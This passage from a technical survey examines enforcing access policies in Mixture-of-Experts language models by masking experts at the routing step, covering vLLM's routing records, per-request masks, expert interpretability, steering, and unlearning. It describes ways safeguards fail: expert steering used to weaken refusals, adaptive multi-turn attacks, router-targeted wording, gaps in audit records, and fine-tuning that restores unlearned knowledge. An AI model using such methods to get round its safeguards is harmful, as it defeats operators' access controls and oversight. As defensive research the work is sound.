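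- When memory runs short, vLLM can pause a request and process its text again later. It drops the routing recorded before the pause, and the client gets an empty value with no explanation.
- If a prompt starts with text that is already in the KV cache, vLLM reuses the stored keys and values and marks those positions −1. Experts did process that text, possibly for another user, but this request's record doesn't list them.
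- Some models guess several tokens ahead and discard wrong guesses. vLLM cuts the record to the accepted tokens, so an expert that ran only for a discarded guess leaves no trace.
- The record arrives only when the request ends, which is too late to stop a forbidden expert from contributing to the answer.

vLLM does reject some unsupported configurations at the start instead of producing incomplete records. One of them is asynchronous scheduling, which would otherwise silently lose the routing for answers that end normally.

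The one-byte version of the recorder fills some of the gaps. It ties each entry to a slot in the KV cache, so entries can persist through a pause, and a request that reuses cached text gets the original expert numbers. But it sets unused entries to zero, which is also the number of the first expert. In a model that selects eight different experts, eight zeros normally mean that nothing was recorded, but the NaN fault in vLLM also selected expert 0 eight times. In a model that selects one expert, a zero is always ambiguous. This version also skips, without raising an error, any layer beyond the number it expects.

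If the program processes a paused request's text a second time, it may choose different experts. Ma and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which training updates the model while an answer is half finished. The first set of experts produced the early tokens, while the second set produced the keys and values used to generate later tokens. An audit log would need to keep both sets.

The documented record also has no field for the policy in force and no signature that would show whether the record was changed later. The serving program writes the record, so an auditor who doesn't trust that program has little reason to trust the record.

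Running the text again only partly checks the record. With a different program, the auditor should expect about 10% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's router decisions to differ even if the record is accurate. Looking for forbidden experts makes more sense than requiring identical lists, because a correct mask keeps a forbidden expert out of every run, however the program rounds its numbers.

### One batch can mix users with different permissions

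Serving programs process tokens from many requests together to use the GPU efficiently. At each layer, the router's logits form a table with a row for each token and a column for each expert. Suppose Alice is allowed to use private expert 6 and Bob is not. Without a mask, Bob's tokens could be routed to that expert, but masking the whole column would block Alice's tokens too.

A policy for individual requests therefore needs a mask for each row:

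$$r'_{t,i} = r_{t,i} + M_{t,i}$$

The entry $M_{t,i}$ is 0 if token t's request may use expert i, and minus infinity otherwise. All tokens in a request, including guessed tokens that the model may later discard, share one pattern of entries, which can differ from one request to another.

For 8,192 tokens and 128 experts, this mask has about a million entries and takes 2.1 megabytes at two bytes each. If the rules differ in all 48 layers, it takes 101 megabytes. A smaller design stores each policy once, in a table P, and gives every token a policy number $c_t$:

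$$M_{t,i} = P_{c_t,\,i}$$

A table of ten policies for 48 layers would take 123 kilobytes, and a table of the tokens' policy numbers would take another 16 kilobytes. The GPU can look up each token's policy while it runs a recorded graph, as long as both tables stay at fixed addresses.

The policy numbers have to come from the scheduler, the part of the serving program that tracks which request each token belongs to, and they have to stay matched to their tokens. In vLLM, the router may receive one GPU group's tokens, the tokens of all groups joined together, or only a slice of one group's tokens. The recorder handles all three cases and stops with an error if the number of rows fits none of them. A mask needs at least as strict a check, because a shift of one row could give Bob's token Alice's permissions.

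Old entries are another risk. vLLM's recorder clears its buffer before every step so that data from finished requests doesn't leak into the next one. The policy numbers also need to be cleared before every step, and they should reset to the most restrictive policy. If they reset to 0 and policy 0 allows only the public experts, a token that the scheduler didn't label can't reach a private one.

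## Do existing experts correspond to topics or behaviours that a policy could name?

A serving program can give each request its own mask, but the operator still has to decide which experts to mask. The simplest plan would be to find the model's existing experts that handle chemistry, for example, and mask them for anyone who isn't allowed to ask about it. This would work only if nearly all of the model's ability in chemistry depended on those experts and the ones the router selected instead couldn't adequately replace them. The masked experts would also have to do little else, or the mask would damage unrelated answers.

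### What single experts respond to

The most encouraging evidence comes from *The Expert Strikes Back*, which describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks. For each expert, the researchers collected the 20 passages in which its weighted output was largest, and a language model wrote a one-sentence label for them. The same model then used the label to pick the ten passages out of 20 in which the expert had been active. Its picks were graded by F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms. A perfect F1 is 1, and accepting every passage would give 0.67. Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9.

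The experts' labels don't look much like the topics in a policy. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 12 responds to descriptions of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Among the published examples, the closest to a chemistry expert is in an early layer of OLMoE. It completes word endings such as "-amine" and "-ase", which appear on medicine labels as well as in chemistry papers.

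The researchers also tested whether the labels predict what an expert contributes. They used the labels of 30 OLMoE experts to generate new sentences in which each expert should favour a certain word. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with the 87.5% expected for an expert with an average load. The router still selected experts more often on the sentences written for them, which is evidence that the labels predict routing. But the researchers didn't remove the experts to see whether the model could work without them, and they advise treating the labels as tentative until someone does.

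*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found a weaker match between experts and topics. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden state as a short list of active features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing. For every expert, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features would fall in one group. On average, they were spread over 11.3 groups in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Random assignment would give 16.6, so an expert's features are somewhat related but far from sharing one topic.

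Lasy and colleagues think balancing over small batches causes part of this mixing. They also suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert with less interference because they rarely come up together.

Given a single description combining an expert's features, a language model could predict the expert's selection with a score of 0.49 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on token statistics. The score of 0.49 is well below those in *The Expert Strikes Back*. The models and tests differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the choice of text. A label based on the passages where an expert contributes most can be accurate for those passages but miss the expert's other uses, which a mask would also remove.

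Zhou and colleagues looked for topics inside the experts instead. They treated each entry of an expert's internal vector as a neuron, which gives 768 neurons per expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each of nine groups of text, including mathematics, medicine and code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

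These neurons are concentrated in certain experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16.2% of experts on average had a disproportionate share of the neurons selected for only one group of text. Together, these experts held 83.1% of those neurons. They received a share of routing that was 26 percentage points higher for their own kind of text than for other kinds.

Topics therefore affect routing, which is more encouraging for an operator than the feature counts. But 16.2% of 128 is about 21 experts per layer, or roughly 1,000 across the model, and other topics use them too. In the six models, only 28% to 40% of a group's selected neurons were exclusive to it. Masking the 21 experts would remove many neurons that other topics use and still leave about a sixth of the exclusive ones. Zhou and colleagues removed a topic's top neurons and report that the model relies on them, but a router mask can't remove individual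 neurons.

### Expert paths are more specific

An expert that seems to handle a mix of unrelated inputs when viewed alone may be one step in a more specific sequence of experts. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) recorded the highest-ranked expert for each of 500 colons at all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something and colons in clock times took visibly different paths, although the token is the same.

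*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a similar example from a model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. The word "bank" shared only 14.3% of its experts between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" at each of the first two routing steps, and 33.3% at the third. A comparison of one word in two phrases doesn't show how common the effect is.

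In a larger test, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through GPT-OSS-20B. They grouped tokens that had the same top expert in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a router reads only part of the hidden state, the same fact that RARE uses to edit hidden states without changing the routing. They split the normalised hidden state into a visible part, which determines the logits, and a blind part, which doesn't affect them:

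$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad W h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

Given only the visible part, a simple classifier identified the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's about 35% of the time. Given the blind part, it predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time. The experts and attention convert information that one router can't read into information that the next router will read, so each layer sorts tokens by a different criterion. A single choice among 32 experts is coarse, but nine consecutive choices allow 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, different sequences.

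They also clustered tokens separately by each part of the hidden state. Clusters based on the visible part grouped tokens by role, and ten tokens from one cluster included 4.3 different tokens on average. Clusters based on the blind part grouped tokens by spelling and mostly repeated one token, so the average was 1.1. At least 95% of the clusters were interpretable in both cases, so interpretability is not unique to the visible part.

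Paths are awkward to use in a policy. Masking an expert in one layer blocks every path that passes through it. To block a single path, software would have to record which experts each token had used and mask the last one only if the earlier ones matched. The token would then take a neighbouring path, and no one has tested whether that path would work any worse. Paths also group individual tokens, such as the names of nutrients, whereas an answer that the policy forbids consists mostly of ordinary words, which take ordinary paths.

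### Routing follows the hidden state

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that experts can be no easier to interpret than hidden states. For two tokens a and b, the logits differ by

$$r_a - r_b = W(h_a - h_b)$$

If two tokens have close hidden states, their logits must be close too, and they will usually get similar experts. Tokens with quite different content can also get the same experts, because the router's weight matrix W removes many of the differences between hidden states. Measurements on five models showed both patterns.

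Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified balancing loss, that balancing makes the router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. If a batch covers only one topic, that includes the topic, which would help to explain why balancing over small batches weakens specialisation.

They then tested whether a shared subject predicts shared experts. They compared the experts that handled 80% of the tokens in each solution, using solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition mathematics questions. Two models' solutions to the same question shared about 60% of these experts, roughly as many as one model's solutions to two different questions. The way a model writes apparently affects routing about as much as the question does. All the questions were mathematics, though, so the test doesn't rule out a difference between mathematics and chemistry.

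They also found that the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B routed a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon to nearly identical experts while the model was reading them. The routing diverged once the model started to answer the question. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by how often the model had used them on a single paragraph. The loss on several kinds of prompts rose by less than 10%, but the loss on answers rose substantially. An operator who tested such a mask only on prompts might conclude that the other 20 experts didn't matter. The effect was absent in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, one of the other models they checked, so an operator would have to test each model separately.

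### What happens when experts are removed

Statistics about which experts run don't show which ones the model depends on. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested four statistics that developers use to choose which experts to delete when shrinking a model: how often an expert runs, its average gate weight when it runs, and the size and variability of its activations. The models tested were OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the older Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B.

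For each statistic, they sampled 200 tokens in each of five layers per model. At each token they measured how much the loss rose when they set the output of the highest-ranked active expert to zero, then did the same for the lowest-ranked. If the statistic measured importance, removing the highest-ranked expert would raise the loss more. In 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, they found no reliable difference, and the average difference was always less than 0.23 of its standard deviation. With 200 tokens per test, they could have missed small effects.

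A token's own gate weights were a slightly better indicator of how much the prediction depends on each expert, but only in the last layer of OLMoE, where the effect was 0.231 standard deviations. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the effect never exceeded 0.098. Even an expert's weight for a specific token is therefore a poor indicator of how much the prediction depends on that expert.

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from single layers of OLMoE, starting with the highest-weighted. In the layers they tested from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, or at most 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 and removing seven raised it by 0.431, or 54% in perplexity.

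If a model can predict ordinary text almost as well after one layer loses most of its active experts, masking one or two is unlikely to remove a capability. The test used encyclopedia text and changed one layer at a time, so masking could do more harm to rare knowledge or when applied in every layer. On the other hand, a mask lets the router choose replacement experts, which this test didn't allow.

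Some experts measurably affect particular predictions. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how far the logit of the true answer, Virginia, exceeded that of a false one, Milan. They then added noise to the tokens that name the road, which reduced the gap. Finally, they used a method called activation patching, in which they put back parts of the calculation from the run without noise to see which parts restored the gap.

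They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested the choice on another 128. Restoring the full expert output of layer 44 widened the gap by 0.901 on average. Restoring only expert 69's contribution widened it by 0.463, or 51.4% as much, which was 0.441 more than the average for the layer's other active experts. Using the same expert's contribution from a different fact didn't help (−0.032), so the original contribution carried information specific to its fact. However, the true answer never became the model's first choice.

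This is good evidence that one expert can matter for factual recall, but it doesn't make expert 69 a useful target for a policy. Lu and colleagues considered only experts that had been active for at least half of the first 128 facts, which came from a general collection. Expert 69 therefore helps to recall facts on many subjects, and masking it would affect all of them. The study also tested whether adding the expert's contribution helps, but not whether the model fails without it. Lu and colleagues found no comparable expert in Mixtral. The one they selected in layer 19 helped less than the other expert active with it, and the effect depended on the pair.

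Behaviours might be easier to locate than facts. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared Mixtral's routing on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Of the model's 256 experts across 32 layers, the busiest 174 accounted for 80% of the routing on harmful prompts, and the busiest 176 accounted for the same share on harmless ones. Most experts were used about equally for both. A few were clearly used more for one type, but Siddiky chose the cut-offs for a clear difference by looking at the same data, and 20 prompts is a very small sample.

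Siddiky then suppressed five experts and counted how many of 100 harmful prompts the model refused or otherwise failed to help with. The count fell from 24 to 14 with one set of experts and from 34 to 22 with another. But the unmodified model's count also differed by 10 between the two experiments, about as much as it fell under suppression, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the effect, if any, is real.

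### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram and colleagues tested whether forcing a model's tokens through the experts associated with a format or concept makes the model produce it. To find those experts, they ran a few example tokens through Qwen3-30B-A3B and noted which expert most often ranked first in each layer. For religion, the examples included "prayer", "scripture" and "faith". They then added 8 to the logits of those experts while the model wrote. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen experts.

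The format test used the colon, which takes different paths in clock times and Python type annotations in most layers. The researchers moved annotation colons onto the clock-time path in 32 layers. The unmodified model continued with types such as "float", while the model on the clock-time path wrote digits. The fraction of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792. Random paths gave 0.018, so the clock-time result is 44 times the random one. Comparing it with the unmodified model seems fairer, and that ratio is only nine. The printed samples are also mostly runs of digits, not times of day.

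For concepts, they built the paths from Chinese tokens and measured English words, so the model couldn't raise the score by repeating the examples. They steered the model in 16 middle layers on 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". On the religion path, the total probability of a list of English religious words was 7.1 times as high as on a random path, and 12.4 times as high for a second, held-out list. The probability was still only 0.0083. In a related test, the unmodified model gave 0.0029, so the increase over normal behaviour is closer to threefold.

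The concept paths hardly changed what the model wrote. On the money path, the probability of money words was 3.6 times the random level, but these words still made up only about 1% of the text, no more than on a random path.

Athmaram and colleagues suspect that formats reach the text because they reinforce themselves. After the model has written one digit, another becomes more likely even without steering. They tested this by steering only part of a 12-token continuation:

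| Tokens steered | Fraction of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

These numbers fit the explanation for digits. The researchers didn't run the same test on concept words, so the idea that concept words lack this self-reinforcement is still a hypothesis.

Of nine concepts, steering worked strongly for religion and money and weakly for law, but had no reliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. The nature path made religious words more likely and nature words less likely, and the law path increased the likelihood of religious words about as much as that of legal ones. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor their distinctiveness explained the differences, so an operator couldn't predict which topics would work. Language couldn't be steered, which agrees with the finding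 by Ye and colleagues that routing in the middle layers hardly depends on it.

Both the choice of expert and its weight mattered. The researchers forced either the religion expert or a random expert into the selected set at several weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, typical of a top-ranked expert, the religion expert raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times the normal level. It had no effect at an equal share of 0.125, and random experts had no effect at any weight. Other experts that ran as often as the religion expert, or had outputs as large, didn't reproduce the effect.

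The results don't carry over well to other models. The table shows how many of six concepts had their own path and how the religion path compared with a random one.

| Model | Selected / routed experts | Concepts with their own path | Religious words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 / 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 / 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 |
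| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the religion path produced less religious vocabulary than a random path. Athmaram and colleagues think this is because the model's small experts and always-on shared experts keep concepts from being concentrated in any single expert. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen1.5-MoE also has a shared expert and responded better than OLMoE, which has none. The routing weights may also matter, since neither DeepSeek-V2-Lite nor OLMoE renormalises them. In OLMoE, format steering failed until the researchers scaled the weights back to their usual total. The fraction of digits then rose from 0.043 to 0.281, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

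The last experiment comes closest to what a policy would do. For 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts per concept, the researchers removed one expert that was on the concept's path and that the router had itself selected. They compared this with removing a similar expert that wasn't on the path. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than in the comparison, but the 95% interval ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less, so the difference wasn't reliable. There was no reliable difference for clock times either, but the model already gave those answers a probability of 99.98%, so the test could hardly have detected one.

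An expert can push a model towards religious words even if the model doesn't need that expert to write about religion. Promoting the expert shows only that it has this effect, but an access policy depends on whether the model needs it. No one has yet removed a whole path of experts to test whether the model loses the concept.

### Steering behaviour with many experts

Better results come from changing many experts at once and aiming at a behaviour instead of a topic. The method of Fayyaz and colleagues, SteerMoE, finds the experts by comparing two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour. For each expert i, it calculates

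$$\Delta_i = \frac{A_i^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A_i^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}}$$

where $A_i$ is the number of tokens in a set for which expert i ran and N is the number of tokens in the set. An expert that ran for 12% of tokens in the first set and 5% in the second would have a difference of 0.07. SteerMoE then activates the experts with the largest positive differences and deactivates those with the largest negative ones.

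To make a model rely more on documents it is given, researchers compared its routing on the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, steering raised the share of faithful answers from 28% to 45% on questions whose documents contradict each other, and from 81% to 97% on a test in which the document contains a deliberately false fact. Accuracy on an ordinary reading test stayed at 95%. The largest gain in any model was 27 percentage points.

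To select experts for safety, they compared refusals of harmful requests with harmful answers to the same requests. The two kinds of response use very different words, so some of the selected experts may handle only the wording of refusals. The largest gain was on prompts designed to get around Qwen3-30B-A3B's training, where steering raised the share of safe responses from 7% to 27%. On each of three plainer sets of harmful requests, at least 98% of the model's responses were already safe without steering. Steering didn't make the models refuse harmless requests. It can also be used to weaken a model's safeguards, so operators need to protect access to the router.

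te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, replace the count with a learned model of routing. They train a small network to predict a behaviour from the router logits of all layers, then use it to find a small set of logit changes that should bring the behaviour about. These changes are finite additions, not the minus infinity of a hard mask, and they apply only while the model reads the prompt. The answer is routed normally.

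They tested three settings on up to seven models, leaving out models that already behaved as intended. The first setting resists attempts to extract harmful answers over several turns of conversation, the second permits adult content in services that allow it, and the third stops a model from giving its own opinion on political questions. The last column shows how much the unwanted side effect increased.

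| Setting | Models | Success before → after | Side effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist multi-turn attacks | 7 | 52.5% → 83.9% | 3.3 more harmless prompts refused |
| Permit adult content | 4 | 52.6% → 82.0% | 2.7 more unrelated harmful requests answered |
| Take no political position | 4 | 31.8% → 75.4% | 2.5 more non-political questions declined |

These gains are much larger than any found in the single-expert tests, and one of them concerns a subject as well as a behaviour. They also vary a lot between models, as the political setting added 64.1 points in a Qwen3-30B-A3B model and 17.2 in Mixtral. te Lintelo and colleagues had to tune the strength separately for each model and setting, and they kept only strengths whose side effects stayed within five points on a separate set of prompts. In one model, the setting used to defend against attacks lowered average accuracy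 on general tests by 4.3 points.

Behaviours may respond better than topics because a refusal is partly a format. Once the model has written the first words of a refusal, the rest tends to follow, as it does with digits. That would also explain how a change confined to the prompt can affect a whole answer, though neither study tested this. A mask of this kind also only strengthens something the model already does some of the time, since the small network has to be trained on examples of both behaviours.

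### What a policy could do with existing experts

An operator could use existing experts to change how often a model behaves in a certain way. If a company wants its assistant to avoid political opinions, raising the rate of avoidance from 32% to 75% without retraining is useful, and the remaining failures may be tolerable, but failures are not tolerable in access control. With the setting meant to resist multi-turn attacks, about one conversation in six still failed. When an attacker who knew about the defence adapted to the model's replies, three models withstood attempts at 74.3% of the goals, up from 30.7%, and the attacker still achieved about a quarter of them.

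A hard mask can reliably keep expert 12 in layer 44 from running, but the model may still produce facts about Iranian geography, because other experts, attention and earlier layers may hold the same facts. None of these studies found a set of existing experts whose removal makes a subject unavailable.

The most promising candidates are the groups of about 21 experts per layer that hold most of a topic's exclusive neurons. A mask could easily exclude them, since it can exclude up to 120 experts in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer. To justify such a mask, an operator would have to apply it in all layers at once and show that the model fails to give full answers on the topic across many phrasings but still works on everything else. A map of these experts might remain accurate after fine-tuning. In the open models that Zhou and colleagues followed through training, the ranking of important neurons kept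 changing during pre-training but hardly changed afterwards, with correlations of 0.997 to 0.998 between successive versions.

Until someone passes that test, a rule such as "no chemistry" can't be translated into a list of existing expert numbers.

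## Why enforce policy at the routing step?

Existing experts don't match the subjects that an operator would want to restrict. A developer can get around this by adding new experts, training them on the restricted material, and masking them for anyone without permission. The case for doing so at the routing step rests on five premises:

1. A sparse Mixture-of-Experts layer already chooses which parameters run for each token, and an expert either runs or doesn't.
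2. Software can restrict that choice before any expert computes anything.
3. The restriction can come from account data, which nothing in the prompt can alter.
4. The choice leaves a record, so an auditor can check which experts ran.
5. A developer can control which text trains an expert, so that withholding the expert withholds something of value.

If these hold, an operator can promise that certain parameters took no part in answering an unauthorised request. Huang and Singh call this property non-participation and write it as

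$$\tau = 0 \implies \text{Exec}(T) \cap \mathcal{E}^{\text{priv}} = \varnothing$$

Here τ is 1 for an authorised request and 0 otherwise, Exec(T) is the set of experts that ran during the request, and $\mathcal{E}^{\text{priv}}$ is the set of private experts.

The value of this promise depends mostly on whether the private experts learned anything in training that the public ones lack, which has little to do with routing. If they didn't, keeping them out achieves nothing.

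### Behaviour and participation

Most safeguards try to change how a model behaves. A system prompt gives the model the operator's instructions, refusal training adjusts the weights so that the model declines certain requests, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. With all three, the same parameters run for every user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that such methods leave the underlying capability intact, so an attacker may still find a way to bring it out.

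A mask controls which experts run, and an operator can check this directly. Suppose a company trains a private expert on unreleased product plans. If it relies on refusals and sees no leaks in 10,000 test prompts, it can be fairly confident that the leak rate is below 0.03% for similar prompts, but an attacker will try other kinds. With a mask, the company can check whether any private expert ran on each actual request, including the attacker's.

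Routing controls and behavioural safeguards can each succeed while the other fails. A model may refuse a request even though the private expert ran, and a differently worded request may then get an answer. Or the router may exclude the private expert, but the model may still answer using public experts that learned the same facts from other data. Huang and Singh therefore think behavioural safeguards are still necessary.

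### Why not remove the knowledge?

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. The developer trains the model further so that it does badly on selected text, called the forget set, but stays good at everything else. One method, RMU, corrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set. Another, MaxEnt, makes the model's predictions on that text as uncertain as possible.

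A model that does badly on the forget set may still have the knowledge, so researchers fine-tune it on a little of that set and see how much comes back. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues tried this in *Gradient Routing* (2024) with a small model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned forests or trees. RMU initially raised the loss on those stories more than the other methods did, but retraining on just 64 stories undid most of the effect. Roland and colleagues saw much the same with MaxEnt in an 800-million-parameter model after retraining on 512 passages.

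Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared unlearning with leaving the knowledge out of the training data. They trained models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. After unlearning with RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, so RMU had apparently left much of the knowledge in place.

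A recovery test can show that unlearning failed, but it can't prove that it worked, because another attack might succeed. Shilov and colleagues list jailbreaks, rephrased questions and even fine-tuning on unrelated tasks as ways other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material. Recovery alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, because a model that never saw the material will learn it given enough data.

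A routing mask avoids this problem because the operator doesn't have to show that any knowledge is gone. The knowledge stays in the private experts' weights, and the mask controls whether those experts run. But this works only while the operator hosts the model. Anyone who has all the weights can run the private experts without the mask, whereas unlearning is meant to keep the knowledge unavailable even then.

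### Is a routing mask a reference monitor?

In computer security, the component that decides who may access what is called a reference monitor. Since the 1970s, the standard test for a reference monitor has been whether it checks every access, resists tampering, and is small enough for people to verify.

Huang and Singh's procedure for handling a request is a useful case to test. At the layers with private experts, authorised requests use only those experts and all other requests use only the public ones. In outline, the software does the following:

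1. It verifies the model and the private weights against their manifests, which list what the files should contain.
2. It turns trusted account data into a yes or no for each request, and treats anything missing or malformed as no.
3. It rejects any KV cache whose policy or model version doesn't match the request.
4. At each layer with private experts, it masks the pool that the request may not use, then selects the top k.
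5. It records the policy decision and the pool selected for each token and layer.
6. It clears the stored state before the next request.

The last step suits an experiment better than a busy service, which has many requests in progress at once.

A mask applied before top-k selection checks every access to an expert as long as the serving program uses the model's ordinary routing code. Fused kernels, recorded graphs and calibration routines can all bypass that code. Requests can also get around the mask through the KV cache, which can hold keys and values that private experts helped compute for another user. A denied request that reused them would benefit from those experts without running them, so the procedure checks the cache first.

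A user's prompt can change the hidden states and the logits, but not the mask. Huang and Singh's software grants access only if the allow_private field in the trusted data has the Boolean value true. It doesn't accept the text "true", a number or a misspelled field name. The mask doesn't protect against someone who can change the serving program or impersonate an authorised user to the identity service.

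The mask is easy to check because it adds one number to each expert's score, but the software that has to apply it is too large to verify. The trusted computing base also includes the identity and policy services, the code that turns policies into masks, the routing implementation, the manifests, the cache separation and the audit tools. Huang and Singh call it substantial and acknowledge that a compromised GPU kernel or cache manager could defeat the guarantee.

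An operator could reduce this dependence by keeping private experts off the servers that handle unauthorised requests. That comes closer to giving users with different permissions separately trained models, which Roland and colleagues call the gold standard. But the operator would lose some of the savings from sharing one model among all users.

### A learned router is not a security boundary

The main objection to routing-level policy is that routers aren't trained to restrict access. An attacker can search for wording that sends tokens to a particular expert, and Huang and Singh themselves cite attacks on routing as a reason not to treat a learned router as a security boundary.

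The objection is correct, so the account system should determine which experts are eligible, and the router should rank only those.

A router trained on restricted data can reveal something about that data even if only permitted experts run, as Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*. Suppose a company trains one router on every team's code, including a secret project's. The secret code affects the router's weights, so it may affect which public experts the router selects and how heavily it weights them.

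Tiwari and colleagues therefore ask for non-interference, a stricter property that they adapt from computer security. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical in every domain the user may access but can differ anywhere else. For every input x, a model trained on either set must give the user the same probabilities over outputs:

$$\mathcal{M}_D(a, x) = \mathcal{M}_{D'}(a, x)$$

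Here a is the user's access policy. If the company replaced the secret project's code with something else and retrained the model, a user without access to that project should see no difference.

Non-participation doesn't guarantee non-interference, because a request can skip a private expert and still use attention layers that reflect the expert's training data. Huang and Singh's design seems to satisfy non-interference for the private experts' training data. They froze the original model before training those experts, so a denied request with a clean cache uses only parameters that the private data never changed. The design would lose this property if someone later fine-tuned the shared parameters on the same data.

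### Earlier models with removable parts

Researchers removed experts from language models before anyone proposed private experts. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) gave every feed-forward layer eight experts, one for each source of training text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. During training, a document's source determines its expert, so there is no learned router. In use, the model can weight the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far.

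Removal was tested by switching off one expert at a time and measuring perplexity on that expert's own kind of text. The results were compared with those of a model trained from scratch without such text.

| Text | Expert available | Expert removed | Never trained on this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
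| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Removing an expert had nearly the same effect as never training on its text. The difference was larger for medical papers, probably because training on them had also changed the attention weights and token embeddings. Gururangan and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that the model forgets a domain when its expert is removed.

Tiwari and colleagues used this modularity for access control. Each security domain, such as a code repository or a discussion forum, has its own expert, while the rest of the model is trained on public data and stays frozen. The software chooses experts by turning the start of the user's text into a vector and comparing it with a vector for each domain the user may access. It never compares the text with other domains, so they can't influence the choice. The same experts then handle a whole stretch of text instead of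 a single token.

This improved perplexity by 38% on forum text and by 44% to 62% on code, compared with a model trained only on public data. It added at most 1.9% to the response time when the experts ran in parallel. Fine-tuning a separate model for every possible access policy instead could require more than 10¹⁵ models for 50 domains.

These designs require labels that identify restricted training text. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, is meant for cases where the labels are incomplete. The whole network helps predict each text, but text labelled as restricted updates only a chosen region in certain layers. The developer later deletes that region. In the test with children's stories, when only some of the forest stories had labels, this left the model less able to predict forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. Removing a DEMix expert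 failed unless every story had a label, because the remaining expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call absorption. Once a region has specialised in a subject, it also helps predict unlabelled text on that subject, which leaves less for the other parameters to learn. But the model also got worse at other stories. With complete labels, and after correcting for this general damage, gradient routing resisted retraining no better than RMU.

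They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by even more, 1.94, on ordinary text. They then repaired the model by fine-tuning it on ordinary text and tried to restore virology by retraining on two examples. The loss ended up 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above on ordinary text. Because the model needs repair after each deletion, this method can't switch a capability on and off between requests.

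The variant by Shilov and colleagues resisted fine-tuning better. In their Wikipedia test, recovering the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, seven times as many as after RMU and slightly more than for the model that had never seen the biology articles. The variant needed about 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general text.

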